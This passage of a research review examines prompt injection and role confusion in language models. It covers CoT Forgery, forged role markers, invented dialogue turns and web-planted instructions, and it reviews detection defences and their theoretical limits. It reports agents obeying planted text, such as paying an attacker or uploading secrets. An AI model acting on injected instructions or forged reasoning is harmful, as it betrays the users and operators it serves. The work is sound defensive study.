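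The chatbot plugins contain the same error. Fifteen of the 17 offer to copy text from the website into the chatbot's knowledge base without separating the shop's own text from customer reviews, and seven insert the retrieved text as a system message. Kaya and colleagues found that chatbots on 13 of 100 online shops could repeat details from reviews. They planted nothing on these sites. In their simulation, attacks through a planted review succeeded least often when the text was inserted under the tool role, and up to five times as often when it was inserted in other ways. Correct role labels therefore reduce the risk even when the attacker does not change the labels.

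### What companies run on live traffic

Kale and Vishwanath describe a common arrangement in which a fast filter screens every tool output and passes suspicious ones to a slower check, such as a second language model. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic runs probes across many of its products that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Some products add "auto mode", in which a classifier also blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past one check on the incoming data and another on the agent's actions.

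The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded without and with these safeguards, for models using extended reasoning.

| Type of work | Safeguard | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Probes | 7.03% → 2.09% | 0.56% → 0.18% |
| Operating a computer | Probes | 7.14% → 5.11% | 0.54% → 0.25% |
| Browsing | Auto mode | 31.5% → 0.08% | 3.70% → 0% |

In the coding and computer tests, switching to the newer model reduced attacks more than adding probes to the old one. Auto mode nearly eliminated successful attacks in the browser, but the test had no condition with probes alone, so it doesn't show how much the check on actions contributed. The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the first two tests and ten in the browser test. In the coding test, they had tuned their method on earlier models. The figures exclude false alarms, which matter a lot for a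 filter that screens every tool result.

The probes rely on content, since they look for text that resembles an instruction. Companies that describe such defences don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

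### Injections on the open web, and the cases nobody counts

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known injection patterns. SecurityWeek reports that it then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the main result, a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of what Google found was simple, and much of it came from site owners running experiments or playing pranks. The 32% figure is a relative increase in planted text and doesn't show how many agents read or obeyed that text.

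The search could find only patterns that Google already knew, and it didn't cover social media, which Google left for a separate study. False positives were overwhelming, because many research papers and security articles quote injections to explain them. Structure wouldn't have helped distinguish these texts from real attacks, since both reach an agent through the same channel and under the same role.

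Some planted pages are clearly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One used a fake documentation page for programmers, with hidden text telling coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. When Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, four made the payment. A log would show a payment in the middle of a coding task, which is a much stronger warning sign than anything in the message roles. Zscaler's test shows that the attack can work, but does not measure how many real victims there were.

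Published cases overrepresent attacks that somebody had a reason to look for or could easily see. Researchers staged the Copilot and GitHub attacks themselves, and several of the other reports come from companies that sell security products. Cline's attacker published software that thousands of people downloaded, whereas an agent that leaks one document may leave nothing for its owner to notice. When Kaya and colleagues forged messages in the plugin study, none of the eight vulnerable plugins showed any sign of it in the site owner's dashboard. Some dashboards still displayed the original greeting after an attacker had replaced it. Owners could have found the forged messages in the model provider's logs with only three of the eight plugins. They might still notice the effects of an attack, such as a chatbot writing code for strangers, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence that attacks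 were rare.

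## Experiments on how models decide who is speaking

Most successful attacks change both structure and wording, so their success rates don't show which one a model uses to identify the speaker. Experiments can separate the two by changing a text's markers or position while keeping its wording fixed, or by rewriting the text inside fixed markers. Studies of both kinds show that models combine several cues and that the combination differs between models.

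### Reading the perceived role from a model's activations

Ye and colleagues built a probe that estimates which role a model attributes to each token. In ordinary conversations, user messages carry user markers but also tend to sound like questions, so a probe trained on them might learn the style instead of the markers. To rule this out, they took 250 passages of non-conversational web text and made five copies of each, one per role: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. (Reasoning, also called chain of thought or CoT, is what a model writes for itself before it answers.) The copies differed only in their markers, so only the markers could cause differences in the model's activations.

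The probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies a token's activations by learned weights and turns the results into five probabilities, one for each role, that add up to 100%. The probability of the reasoning role is the token's reasoning score, which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness". The scores for the other roles are defined the same way.

They then applied the probe to a conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. They scored the conversation with the correct markers, with no markers, and with all of it inside a single user message. The table shows the average scores.

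| Markers | Reasoning score of the model's reasoning | Assistant score of its answers | User score of the user's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 96% | 74% |
| None | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Everything marked as user | 85% | 92% | 82% |

In the third version, the reasoning was marked as user text, but its user score was only 2%, so style had a larger effect than markers where the two disagreed. The probe had learned only the effect of markers, so a high reasoning score on unmarked text means a reasoning-like style changes the activations much as a reasoning marker does.

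The result also held for 200 conversations and four open-weight models when all the text was inside tool markers, as in an indirect injection. Text written by users kept an average user score of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and its tool score never exceeded 20%. The models' own replies kept an assistant score of 85% to 98%. This matters for role reversal because text in a model's own voice still registers as its own when it arrives from a tool. But the models had written those replies themselves, so the test doesn't show how high an attacker's imitation would score.

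The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the largest models might behave differently. A later write-up, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), adds that the probe could distinguish user text from assistant text in every model tested, but could distinguish reasoning less often. Gpt-oss-20b, the model in the tomato example, was an especially clear case.

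### Forged reasoning

A model normally acts on the conclusions of its own reasoning without rechecking them. Ye and colleagues designed an attack, CoT Forgery, to exploit this. The attacker uses another language model to write fake reasoning that imitates the target's typical style and concludes that the request is allowed, then adds it to a user message or tool output.

They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with 0% to 4% of requests sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. When forged reasoning followed the request, average compliance was about 60%, ranging from 17% for one of the GPT-5 models to over 80% for o4-mini and the gpt-oss models. In a second test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden order to upload a file of secrets. The order alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded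 26% of the time. With forged reasoning, it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time.

The argument itself might have persuaded the models, so these numbers alone don't prove that they mistook the reasoning for their own. Ye and colleagues therefore tried absurd arguments, such as the claim that a request is acceptable because the user is wearing a green shirt. These succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered.

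Style mattered far more. When a language model rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary prose without changing its argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Further tests on gpt-oss-20b changed one feature at a time.

| What the rewriting removed | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
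| The five most typical two-word phrases | 60% | 42% |
| The clipped, fragmentary syntax | 42% | 26% |
| All stylistic features | 20% | 10% |

Replacing one common phrase cut success by 19 percentage points. A single space can also matter. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a text. Only the version without the space strongly raised the reasoning score. The success rates in the table's first and last rows match the averages for all six models, although Ye and colleagues report over 80% for gpt-oss-20b in the main test, so the ranking of the features is more informative than the exact rates.

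All of these models date from 2025. By June 2026, according to the write-up, leading closed models mostly resisted CoT Forgery. Ye and colleagues think the closed models have learned to discount text that sounds like reasoning, including their own reasoning, and still don't identify its source correctly. They give no probe results for the closed models, whose activations outsiders can't read.

### Predicting success before the model answers

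If role confusion causes these attacks to succeed, the probe's reasoning score for the attacker's text should predict the outcome before the model produces any output. Ye and colleagues ranked 626 attempts by this score. Half used the original forged reasoning and half used the restyled version. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. Because the sample mixes the two versions, this result partly repeats the restyling test.

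A second test is more convincing because it varied only the text around the attacker's command. The researchers hid the same command, to upload a file, in web pages with 212 different framings. Some labeled the next passage in plain words as coming from the user, others imitated another model's markers, and some gave no role. The probe scored only the words of the command. Over 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

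A regression that controlled for the claimed role still found a strong link between the user score and attack success. Differences between claimed roles, such as user framings being better attacks for some other reason, therefore don't fully explain the link. The coefficient of 6.01 means that a rise of ten percentage points in the user score goes with about 80% higher odds of success, since e^0.601 is about 1.8. This doesn't prove that the score measures a cause of success.

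Framings that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Style is the main cue in this work, but Ye and colleagues' results show that other cues, such as a plain statement of who is speaking, also affect the perceived role.

### "Who Said What"

Edelman and colleagues summarise the earlier work as the hypothesis that models determine roles from style alone, which their own experiments contradict. They tested the cues separately with a task called "Who Said What", in which the model reads a conversation and must say whether the message containing a short quotation was a tool result. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". The task measures only attribution, so the results don't depend on whether a model is willing to carry out a harmful request.

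In the version with misleading content, several consecutive messages from a real conversation are joined into one, with genuine markers only around the combined message. The model is then asked for the role of a passage in the middle that originally had a different role. A model that relies on wording would give the original role, which is now wrong.

The version with fake structure fills every message with random web text, so the wording gives no cues about who is speaking. The attacker puts forged markers around part of a message. If models used style alone, these markers should have no effect.

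Misleading content and forged markers both caused errors, but models differed in which misled them more. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made mistakes with misleading content but failed when the markers were forged. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with forged markers. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B got every case of both kinds wrong.

Edelman and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they word the question, so one model's profile may not carry over to other situations. They tried several styles of forged marker on each model and reported the most effective one, so the scores for forged markers are closer to a worst case than those for misleading content. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact ranking, because forged markers caused errors even when the text gave no clue to the role.

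### How training can replace one weakness with another

To see how a model comes to rely on one cue or the other, Edelman and colleagues trained a very small, two-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on artificial conversations made of random tokens instead of words. Users and tools draw their tokens from different distributions, as if each had a typical vocabulary. The assistant has one vocabulary for replying to users and another for replying to tools, so the network has to identify the last speaker to predict the assistant's next token.

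Training has three phases, modelled on those of a real chat model:

1. In pretraining (500 steps), 90% of the documents have no markers at all. The rest have markers made of ordinary tokens, much like the speaker names in a transcript on a website.
2. In instruction tuning (200 steps), genuine special tokens surround every message, and the vocabulary always matches the role.
3. In adversarial training (400 steps), half of the documents contain user messages with tool vocabulary or tool messages with user vocabulary. The correct reply still follows the true role.

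The researchers then tried three kinds of injection. A content-only injection is a tool message that uses the user's vocabulary. A structure-only injection keeps the tool's vocabulary but adds forged markers, made of ordinary tokens, that seem to end the tool message and start a user message. A full injection uses both the forged markers and the user's vocabulary. The table shows whether the network usually identified the true role.

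| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Yes | Yes |
| Content only | No | Yes |
| Structure only | Yes | No |
| Full injection | No | No |

Adversarial training fixed the weakness it targeted but created the opposite one, and the full injection became only slightly less successful. The network's attention weights, which measure how much it draws on each earlier token, help explain these results. After instruction tuning, attention fell mainly on nearby content. Adversarial training shifted it to the latest role word that seemed to start a message, whether the marker before it was genuine or forged.

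Edelman and colleagues also proved that the same two-layer design can carry out either rule, depending on its weights. For the content rule, each token x gets the score log(D_u(x)/D_t(x)), where D_u(x) and D_t(x) are its frequencies in user and tool messages. A token that makes up 4% of user text and 1% of tool text scores log 4, or about 1.39, while one with the opposite frequencies scores −1.39. The network averages the scores of nearby tokens and outputs "user" if the result is positive.

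To apply the structural rule, the network finds the latest start marker and reads the role word after it. A number η sets how much a forged marker counts, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (treated as genuine). At η = 0, the network handles all three injections correctly. In a conversation without forged markers, η multiplies zero, so it doesn't affect the output. The last two training phases contain no forged markers, so they don't push η towards 0. Perfect performance on such data therefore can't show which rule a model has learned.

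The proof shows that a network could work this way, but not that training must produce such a network. The pretraining data also favour the unsafe rule, because markers made of ordinary tokens reliably identify the speaker in that data. Real web text contains labelled dialogues too, but experiments on a small artificial model can't show how strongly they affect a large one.

A test on Qwen3.5-27B suggests the problem isn't limited to the small network. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on "Who Said What" questions with misleading content and another on questions with forged markers. The table gives the share of correct answers. None of its attacks appeared in the training data.

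| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist new attacks of the kind it had trained on, but gained at best partial protection against the other kind. A score of 0% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, so the false cue consistently determined the answer. The researchers didn't train a copy on both kinds of attack. Such a copy might have learned to resist both, though other false cues could remain.

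### Position as a shortcut

A model can also learn to use a text's position in place of its role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) while testing whether training on the instruction hierarchy teaches models to recognise roles. They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on instruction-hierarchy data. Each test had a system message with a rule about what to refuse and a user request that broke it. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore the rule, either to the user message or to the system message.

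A model that distinguishes roles correctly should refuse when the user message tries to cancel the system message's rule, and be more willing to comply when the system message cancels it, because the system message has the authority to do so. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. The fine-tuned version refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so it had become less sensitive to the role. It seems to have learned to reject a suspicious sentence wherever it appeared. If the test had put attacks only in user messages, the fine-tuned model would have appeared to succeed.

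Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, where the system message set a task and the user message was data that could be mistaken for an instruction. The model learned to recognise typical tasks instead of roles. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of attacks the model resisted on one test from 33% to 96%.

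The retrained model then relied on position. In one test, the system message asked it to check whether the user had given a password, and the user message tried to make it print a different word. The model answered correctly every time when the task came first. When a few harmless general instructions came before the task, accuracy fell below 50%, although the task was still in the system message.

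Those extra instructions added meaning as well as distance, so the researchers tested the effect of distance separately. In one test they inserted meaningless tokens, and in another they changed only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the stream. Both changes gradually weakened the task's authority.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues left a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system and user messages during fine-tuning. On one set of attacks, this raised the share that Llama resisted from 33% to 62% and the share that Gemma-2-9B resisted from 70% to 92%. On a harder set, the gains were smaller, from 33% to 37% for Llama and from 37% to 50% for Gemma. Giving the marker tokens extra training helped much less.

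Ye and colleagues found the same shortcut in gpt-oss-20b's activations. They removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system message 100 tokens from the start. The unmarked text at the beginning had system scores near 100%, but the real system message scored about 5%. They ran this test on only one model.

Position also affects which instruction a model follows. Laddha and colleagues kept pairs of conflicting instructions fixed and changed their order, role and label. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 26 setups of 14 models, most of which ran both with and without reasoning. When both instructions were in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of the two. When the instructions were in separate messages, the range was 23% to 63%. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one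 message can therefore give a different result from one that separates them, even if the wording is the same.

In a five-way example, the system message, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different format for data field names. Qwen3-8B used the format from the tool result. When models chose between two instructions, at most 2.9% of their replies flagged the conflict or hedged, so a user would seldom learn from the reply that the model had ignored an instruction.

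### When the system role adds little authority

A model may identify the system message correctly and still not give it priority. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested this with 41 pairs of conflicting rules, such as replying in plain prose or in JSON. They measured how often a model followed the first rule when it was in the system message and the second was in the user message, and compared this with how often it did so when both rules were in the user message. The difference measures how much authority the system role adds.

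The system role raised compliance by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and by 20 for gpt-oss-20b. It made almost no difference for Gemma-3-27B, whose template has no system role and puts the system text in the user's turn. It lowered compliance by 15 to 29 points for two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B. All eight models followed each rule at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, so the differences don't come from the rules being too hard to follow.

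Laddha and colleagues found a similar reversal. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, a policy at the start of the conversation took precedence less often in the system message than in a labelled user message with the same words. This happened in all 26 setups, by 6 to 49 points. But the system role itself may not be the cause. The templates also put the tool definitions in the system message, which changes the policy's position relative to them, and the drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

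These behavioural tests don't show whether a model misidentified the role or identified it correctly and followed the other instruction anyway. Ye and colleagues offer some evidence for misidentification. In 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the ratio of system to user scores in gpt-oss-20b predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. The ratio predicts better than chance but leaves many outcomes unexplained.

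Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the activations just before the reply reached 97% accuracy, with both outcomes weighted equally. A classifier without activations reached 80% using which rules were in conflict, which one was in the system message, and the style of each message. A content-free detector wouldn't have access to the rules or the style, so the 80% doesn't show how well one would perform.

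### What a record of the conversation would show

The restyling test most clearly shows the limit of a structural detector. Both versions of the forged reasoning add one paragraph at the same place in a user message, under the correct role, yet one succeeded about six times as often as the other. A spoof that relies only on style leaves no structural sign, so a detector would need the text or the model's activations to find it.

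Forged markers can also leave the list of messages unchanged, but they sometimes leave evidence in the token IDs. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan and colleagues, 2026) kept every character of a malicious tool result the same and varied only whether the software turned the forged markers into genuine special tokens or ordinary ones. The attack was stronger with genuine special tokens, but a text log shows the same string in both cases. A check of the token IDs could find a special token inside a message, where none should occur, without interpreting the message. The check would find nothing when the software correctly turns forged markers into ordinary tokens, as it did in Edelman and colleagues' attacks.

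Invented turns leave more evidence. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful material to four open-weight models in different forms. A judge model rated the replies from 0 to 5, and the table shows the average share of requests that reached each level.

| Form of the input | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final request alone | 37.5% | 9% |
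| Whole dialogue in one user message | 73.5% | 29% |
| Same dialogue as separate user and assistant turns | 97.5% | 90% |

Separate turns made a large difference, especially at the highest level. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues had searched for dialogues that worked as separate turns, which may have favoured that form. As with the forged histories described earlier, the application can detect invented assistant turns by checking its own records, but this check doesn't catch a dialogue typed into one user message. An attacker can therefore avoid the check by using a single message, with somewhat less success.

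## What theory says a content-free check can and cannot decide

In the experiments above, the software's records contained evidence of invented assistant turns but not of text that only imitated another role's style. A short probability argument shows that this difference limits every detector. A more specific theorem is meant to establish which attacks a check outside the model can catch.

### The limit for any detector

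Let S be everything a content-free detector receives about a conversation, such as roles, sources, lengths and tool calls. Let P be the probability distribution of S in attacks, and Q its distribution in harmless conversations. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of outcomes under P and Q. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. If S has finitely many possible values, TV(P, Q) is half the sum of |P(s) − Q(s)| over all values s.

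In this invented example, the detector knows only the length of a tool result.

| Length | Attacks | Harmless conversations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 50% | −30 |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | −10 |
| Long | 50% | 10% | +40 |

Ignoring the signs, the differences add up to 80 points, so the distance is 0.4.

At any threshold, a detector flags some set A of possible values of S. Its true-positive rate is P(A) and its false-positive rate is Q(A). The difference, P(A) − Q(A), can't exceed TV(P, Q), which is the largest such difference over all sets. A detector that decides some cases at random averages over several sets, and an average can't exceed the maximum. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses this argument for machine-written text, but the proof holds for any two distributions.

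In the example, flagging only long results catches 50% of attacks but also flags 10% of harmless conversations, a difference of 40 points. Flagging medium results as well raises these rates to 80% and 50%, which reduces the difference to 30 points. No algorithm using length alone can do better than 40 points. Only more information, such as the source of the result, could raise this limit.

The same paper shows that the AUROC can't exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance. At a distance of 0.4, the limit is 0.82, and the best detector in the example reaches 0.735. Practical use requires a larger distance, at least 0.89 to catch 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%.

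Repeated observation can help. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows, if it is above 0 for a single sample. If it is 0, more samples don't help. Suppose an operator sees ten tool results from each source and flags every source with at least three long ones. This rule flags about 95% of attackers and 7% of harmless sources. But messages from one source are seldom independent, and an attacker may need only one attempt.

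### A rewritten history and a rewritten email

Suppose the software stores a hash of the conversation after every turn and compares it with a hash of the history it is about to send to the model. S is then whether the hashes match. They always match in harmless conversations and almost certainly differ if someone has rewritten the history, so the distance is very close to 1 and a nearly perfect detector exists. If the application itself shortened 3% of harmless histories without updating the hash, the distance would fall to 0.97, and the check would flag that 3%.

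Suppose an attacker replaces a harmless sentence in a supplier's email with a hostile one of the same length. The sender, role, position and length are unchanged, so S has the same distribution in both cases and the distance is 0. A detector that uses only S and flags 30% of the hostile emails must also flag 30% of the harmless ones.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built 4,200 pairs of emails much like this for *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. In each pair, one clause either claims that the assistant already has permission to reply or merely invites a reply. Two of Meta's injection classifiers, which read the full text, had AUROCs of only 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. Unlike the structural records, the texts differ, so a better classifier could separate them. Meta's classifiers look for typical injection wording, which these emails don't contain.

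Structural evidence can still appear when the agent responds. *ReasoningBomb* (2026), a paper on inputs that make models reason at wasteful length, uses a related distance measure and splits it into a part from the prompt and a part from the response. In the email example, the structural difference in the prompt is zero, so any structural evidence must come from the agent's actions. An action log can't be used to detect the attack either if the agent takes the same actions during harmless work.

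In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) describe a similar limit for a classifier that uses only a model's internal representations to tell trusted from untrusted text. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the classifier's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of their representations. They conclude that training alone can't guarantee perfect protection against injection.

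The overlap is obvious for single tokens, because the word "the" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions of activations deeper in the model also overlap. Edelman and colleagues constructed a two-layer network that keeps the roles apart when it ignores forged markers, so this overlap isn't inevitable. Pant and colleagues' result also doesn't cover systems in which separate software decides which tools the agent may use, because that software can consult the true role labels instead of inferring them from the model's activations.

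### Three places to attack a conversation

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom develop the more specific theory in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*. They study attacks that make a model accept a false statement, and classify them by which part of the input the attacker has to change.

| Layer | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Stored history | A false answer inserted among the model's earlier replies | Compare the history's hash with the stored one |
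| Supplied content | An invented journal excerpt presented as a search result | Compare the source record with a list of expected sources |
| Current instruction | An order to treat a false statement as true | Filter out instructions that look like overrides |

An attack belongs to a layer if preventing changes to that part of the input would make the attack fail against every model. The layer depends on how the attack arrives, so the same false statement can belong to different layers. The theorem covers only "atomic" attacks, which make a single change to one part of the input in one turn.

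Giovanny and colleagues define security as a game that the attacker and the checks play at every turn:

1. The attacker chooses an attack and makes the change.
2. The three checks examine the conversation before the software sends it to the model.
3. If a check flags a change to the history or content, the software restores the last clean version and the attack fails. If the instruction filter reacts, the software removes the instruction or refers it for further review.
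4. Otherwise, the model replies, and the attacker wins if the reply accepts the false statement.

The coverage theorem states that the checks block every atomic attack in the history and content layers, and that they are sound for all three layers, meaning they never flag a clean conversation. However, the proof covers only part of the content layer and shows soundness only for the hash and source checks. Giovanny and colleagues themselves argue that a filter that blocks every override-like instruction must also block some legitimate ones.

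### A hash protects history but not truth

The first lemma used to prove the theorem is that a hash detects every change to the stored history and never flags an unchanged one. It never flags an unchanged history because identical texts always have identical hashes. Detecting every change depends on nobody being able to find different texts with the same hash. Such texts must exist, because SHA-256, the hash function the check uses, has 2^256 possible values, while the number of possible texts is unlimited. But nobody knows a feasible way to find them.

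Another lemma is that the hash and source checks give the same result whichever model the application uses, because they don't involve the model. A company that switches models doesn't need to retest whether these checks detect a change, but it still has to test how the new model responds to attacks that get through.

The remaining lemma is that a matching hash shows only that the history is the one the software stored, not that its contents are true. If the assistant gives the wrong opening time for a museum, the software stores and hashes the wrong answer, and every later check passes.

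Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured how much damage plain false statements can do in an agent's long-term memory, such as an entry recording that a user has 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. When such entries made up 1.2% of the memory, the agent's accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of indirect injections in a separate test rejected none of the 360 false memories. They contained no instructions, and recognising the errors would have required knowing the correct answers.

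### Forged sources and compromised sources

The source check relies on a registry of expected sources that the attacker can't edit. It flags content whose source record is missing or doesn't match the registry. Suppose an attacker presents an invented rule as a page from a company's staff handbook. The registry has no matching entry, so the check catches the forgery. If the attacker instead breaks into the handbook's server and edits the real page, the address, role and time are all genuine. The record looks the same as after a legitimate edit, so the distance is 0 again.

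Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge this in their proof, which covers only fabrications that show up in the source record. That excludes a large class of attacks, including ordinary emails that contain a hostile sentence, because the record correctly lists a stranger as the sender. The attacks on Copilot and GitHub described earlier worked this way.

The check also looks for text markers that imitate those of another role. The source record doesn't show these imitations, so the software has to search the text for them, and that part of the check isn't content-free.

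A correct source record can also become misleading as the agent works. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's web page and saves a summary. If the software records the agent as the author, the stranger's claim appears to come from a trusted source. Karunanidhi cites a computer-checked proof by Louck that no defence based on the text's content or processing history is secure against this kind of laundering. The software has to record the original source when it first stores the text and keep that record attached through every summary.

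Distrusting every outside source can also make a system reject correct information. Karunanidhi's system ranked memories by similarity to the question, with a penalty for untrusted sources. The original penalty could offset a similarity advantage of at most 0.175, but the attacker gained an advantage of 0.32 by phrasing the false memories like the question. A larger penalty restored much of the lost accuracy. But when the correct answers also came from untrusted sources, the system excluded them, and accuracy fell to 4%.

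### Can a check detect overrides without false alarms?

Giovanny and colleagues claim that no check outside the model can detect overrides at the instruction layer without false positives, though they describe this claim as informal. Their argument starts from two prompts that differ as text but have the same effect on the model. They say that a check that doesn't consult the model can't tell them apart, because the prompts "share no observable difference". A check that does consult the model has to run it on the attack, which makes the check a target too.

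The argument's first step doesn't follow, because the prompts are different strings and any check that reads them can detect a difference. The check also may not need to separate them, since flagging both is correct if both are attacks. The argument needs one attack and one legitimate prompt that the check can't tell apart, and the fact that two prompts have the same effect on the model doesn't guarantee that such a pair exists.

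The second step is also too strong. Software can run a copy of the model that has no access to tools, then discard the copy's answer. An attack might fool the copy, which is a practical weakness, but that possibility doesn't prove that every such check must fail.

A filter that receives only the text cannot always tell an injection from a normal request. "Send the draft to Dana" is a normal request when the user types it and an injection when it appears on a stranger's web page. If the filter flags the sentence, it blocks the user, and if it doesn't, it lets the attacker through. A reliable record of where the sentence came from distinguishes the two cases without any analysis of the wording.

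An attack and a legitimate request can have the same text and the same source. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The claim may be true or false, and the agent has no way to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that the two error rates must then add up to 1. The agent receives the same information in both cases, so it pays with the same probability p. It therefore pays the attacker with probability p and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, and at least one of these errors has a probability of 50% or more.

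This proof starts with one legitimate case and one attack that look identical, so it avoids the gap in the override argument. It doesn't show that such pairs exist in every application. If the agent can ask the head of department, for instance, the two cases no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work more independently, but this isn't part of the theorem.

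In one of their experiments, an attacking model repeatedly revised emails to make an assistant send a message the user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. Its most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. Better records might help here, because software could compare the quotation with the user's sent mail and find that no such message existed.

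Reading the text doesn't guarantee detection either. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) describes attacks that a filter can't feasibly distinguish from innocent prompts, given standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions. The attacker encrypts a harmful prompt so that it looks random, then uses the encrypted text in place of the random choices a language model makes when it writes an ordinary prompt. The target model can recover and decrypt the hidden text, but the filter can't. The proof uses a specially designed target model, so it shows that such filters can't protect every possible model, not that today's commercial models have this weakness.

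### Fragments that mislead together

The coverage theorem does not apply to attacks split into pieces that have no effect on their own. For example, one note moves a meeting to the afternoon, a second places all afternoon meetings in the annex, and a third announces that the annex is closed. An agent that reads all three may conclude that the meeting is off. Each note can come from a genuine source, leave the stored history unchanged and contain no instruction.

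Giovanny and colleagues prove that such an attack can pass all three checks, which examine each piece separately. The proof starts with pieces that each check would accept, so the result follows almost immediately. Experiments are needed to show whether the pieces mislead a model together. Giovanny and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues' attack on agent memory, which succeeded 43.8% of the time with two fragments and 77.1% with six.

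They infer that catching these attacks requires moving beyond checks outside the model, or accepting the false alarms that come with monitoring whole conversations. But the theorem rules out only checks that treat the pieces separately. Suppose two notes each come from source A half the time and source B half the time, in attacks and harmless conversations alike. If the notes always share a source in harmless conversations and never do in attacks, the distance between attacks and harmless conversations is 0 for each note alone but 1 for the pair. A check that compared the two source records would catch every attack without reading the text. Real attacks won't follow such a clear pattern, and an attacker who knows about the check can use one source for both notes.

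### What the definitions and assumptions contribute

Much of the coverage theorem is true by definition. The three layers make up everything the model receives, and an atomic attack changes only one of them, so every atomic attack belongs to exactly one layer. Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that this holds "by construction". An attack belongs to the history layer only if it depends on changing the stored history, which is what the hash check detects. Besides the security of the hash, the guarantee depends mostly on assumptions about what the attacker can't change.

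The check works only if the attacker can't alter the stored hashes, the registry of sources or the last clean copy of the conversation. Anyone can compute a plain hash, so an attacker who can write to both the conversation history and the stored hashes can change the history and store a new hash to match. In the paper's test of this, the check caught none of the 20 attacks. A digital signature prevents this kind of attack, provided the attacker doesn't have the secret key. An insider with the key can still store a false statement that passes every check, although the signature helps investigators trace it.

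The theorem also assumes a trustworthy orchestrator, the software that assembles the conversation and runs the checks. It has to record sources correctly and store a new hash after each legitimate edit. Cline's software didn't record the source of the issue title it pasted into its instructions, so a later source check would have missed the attack. A visitor using any of the eight vulnerable chatbot plugins could have replaced a plain hash in the browser as easily as the history.

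## Tests of checks on stored history and message source

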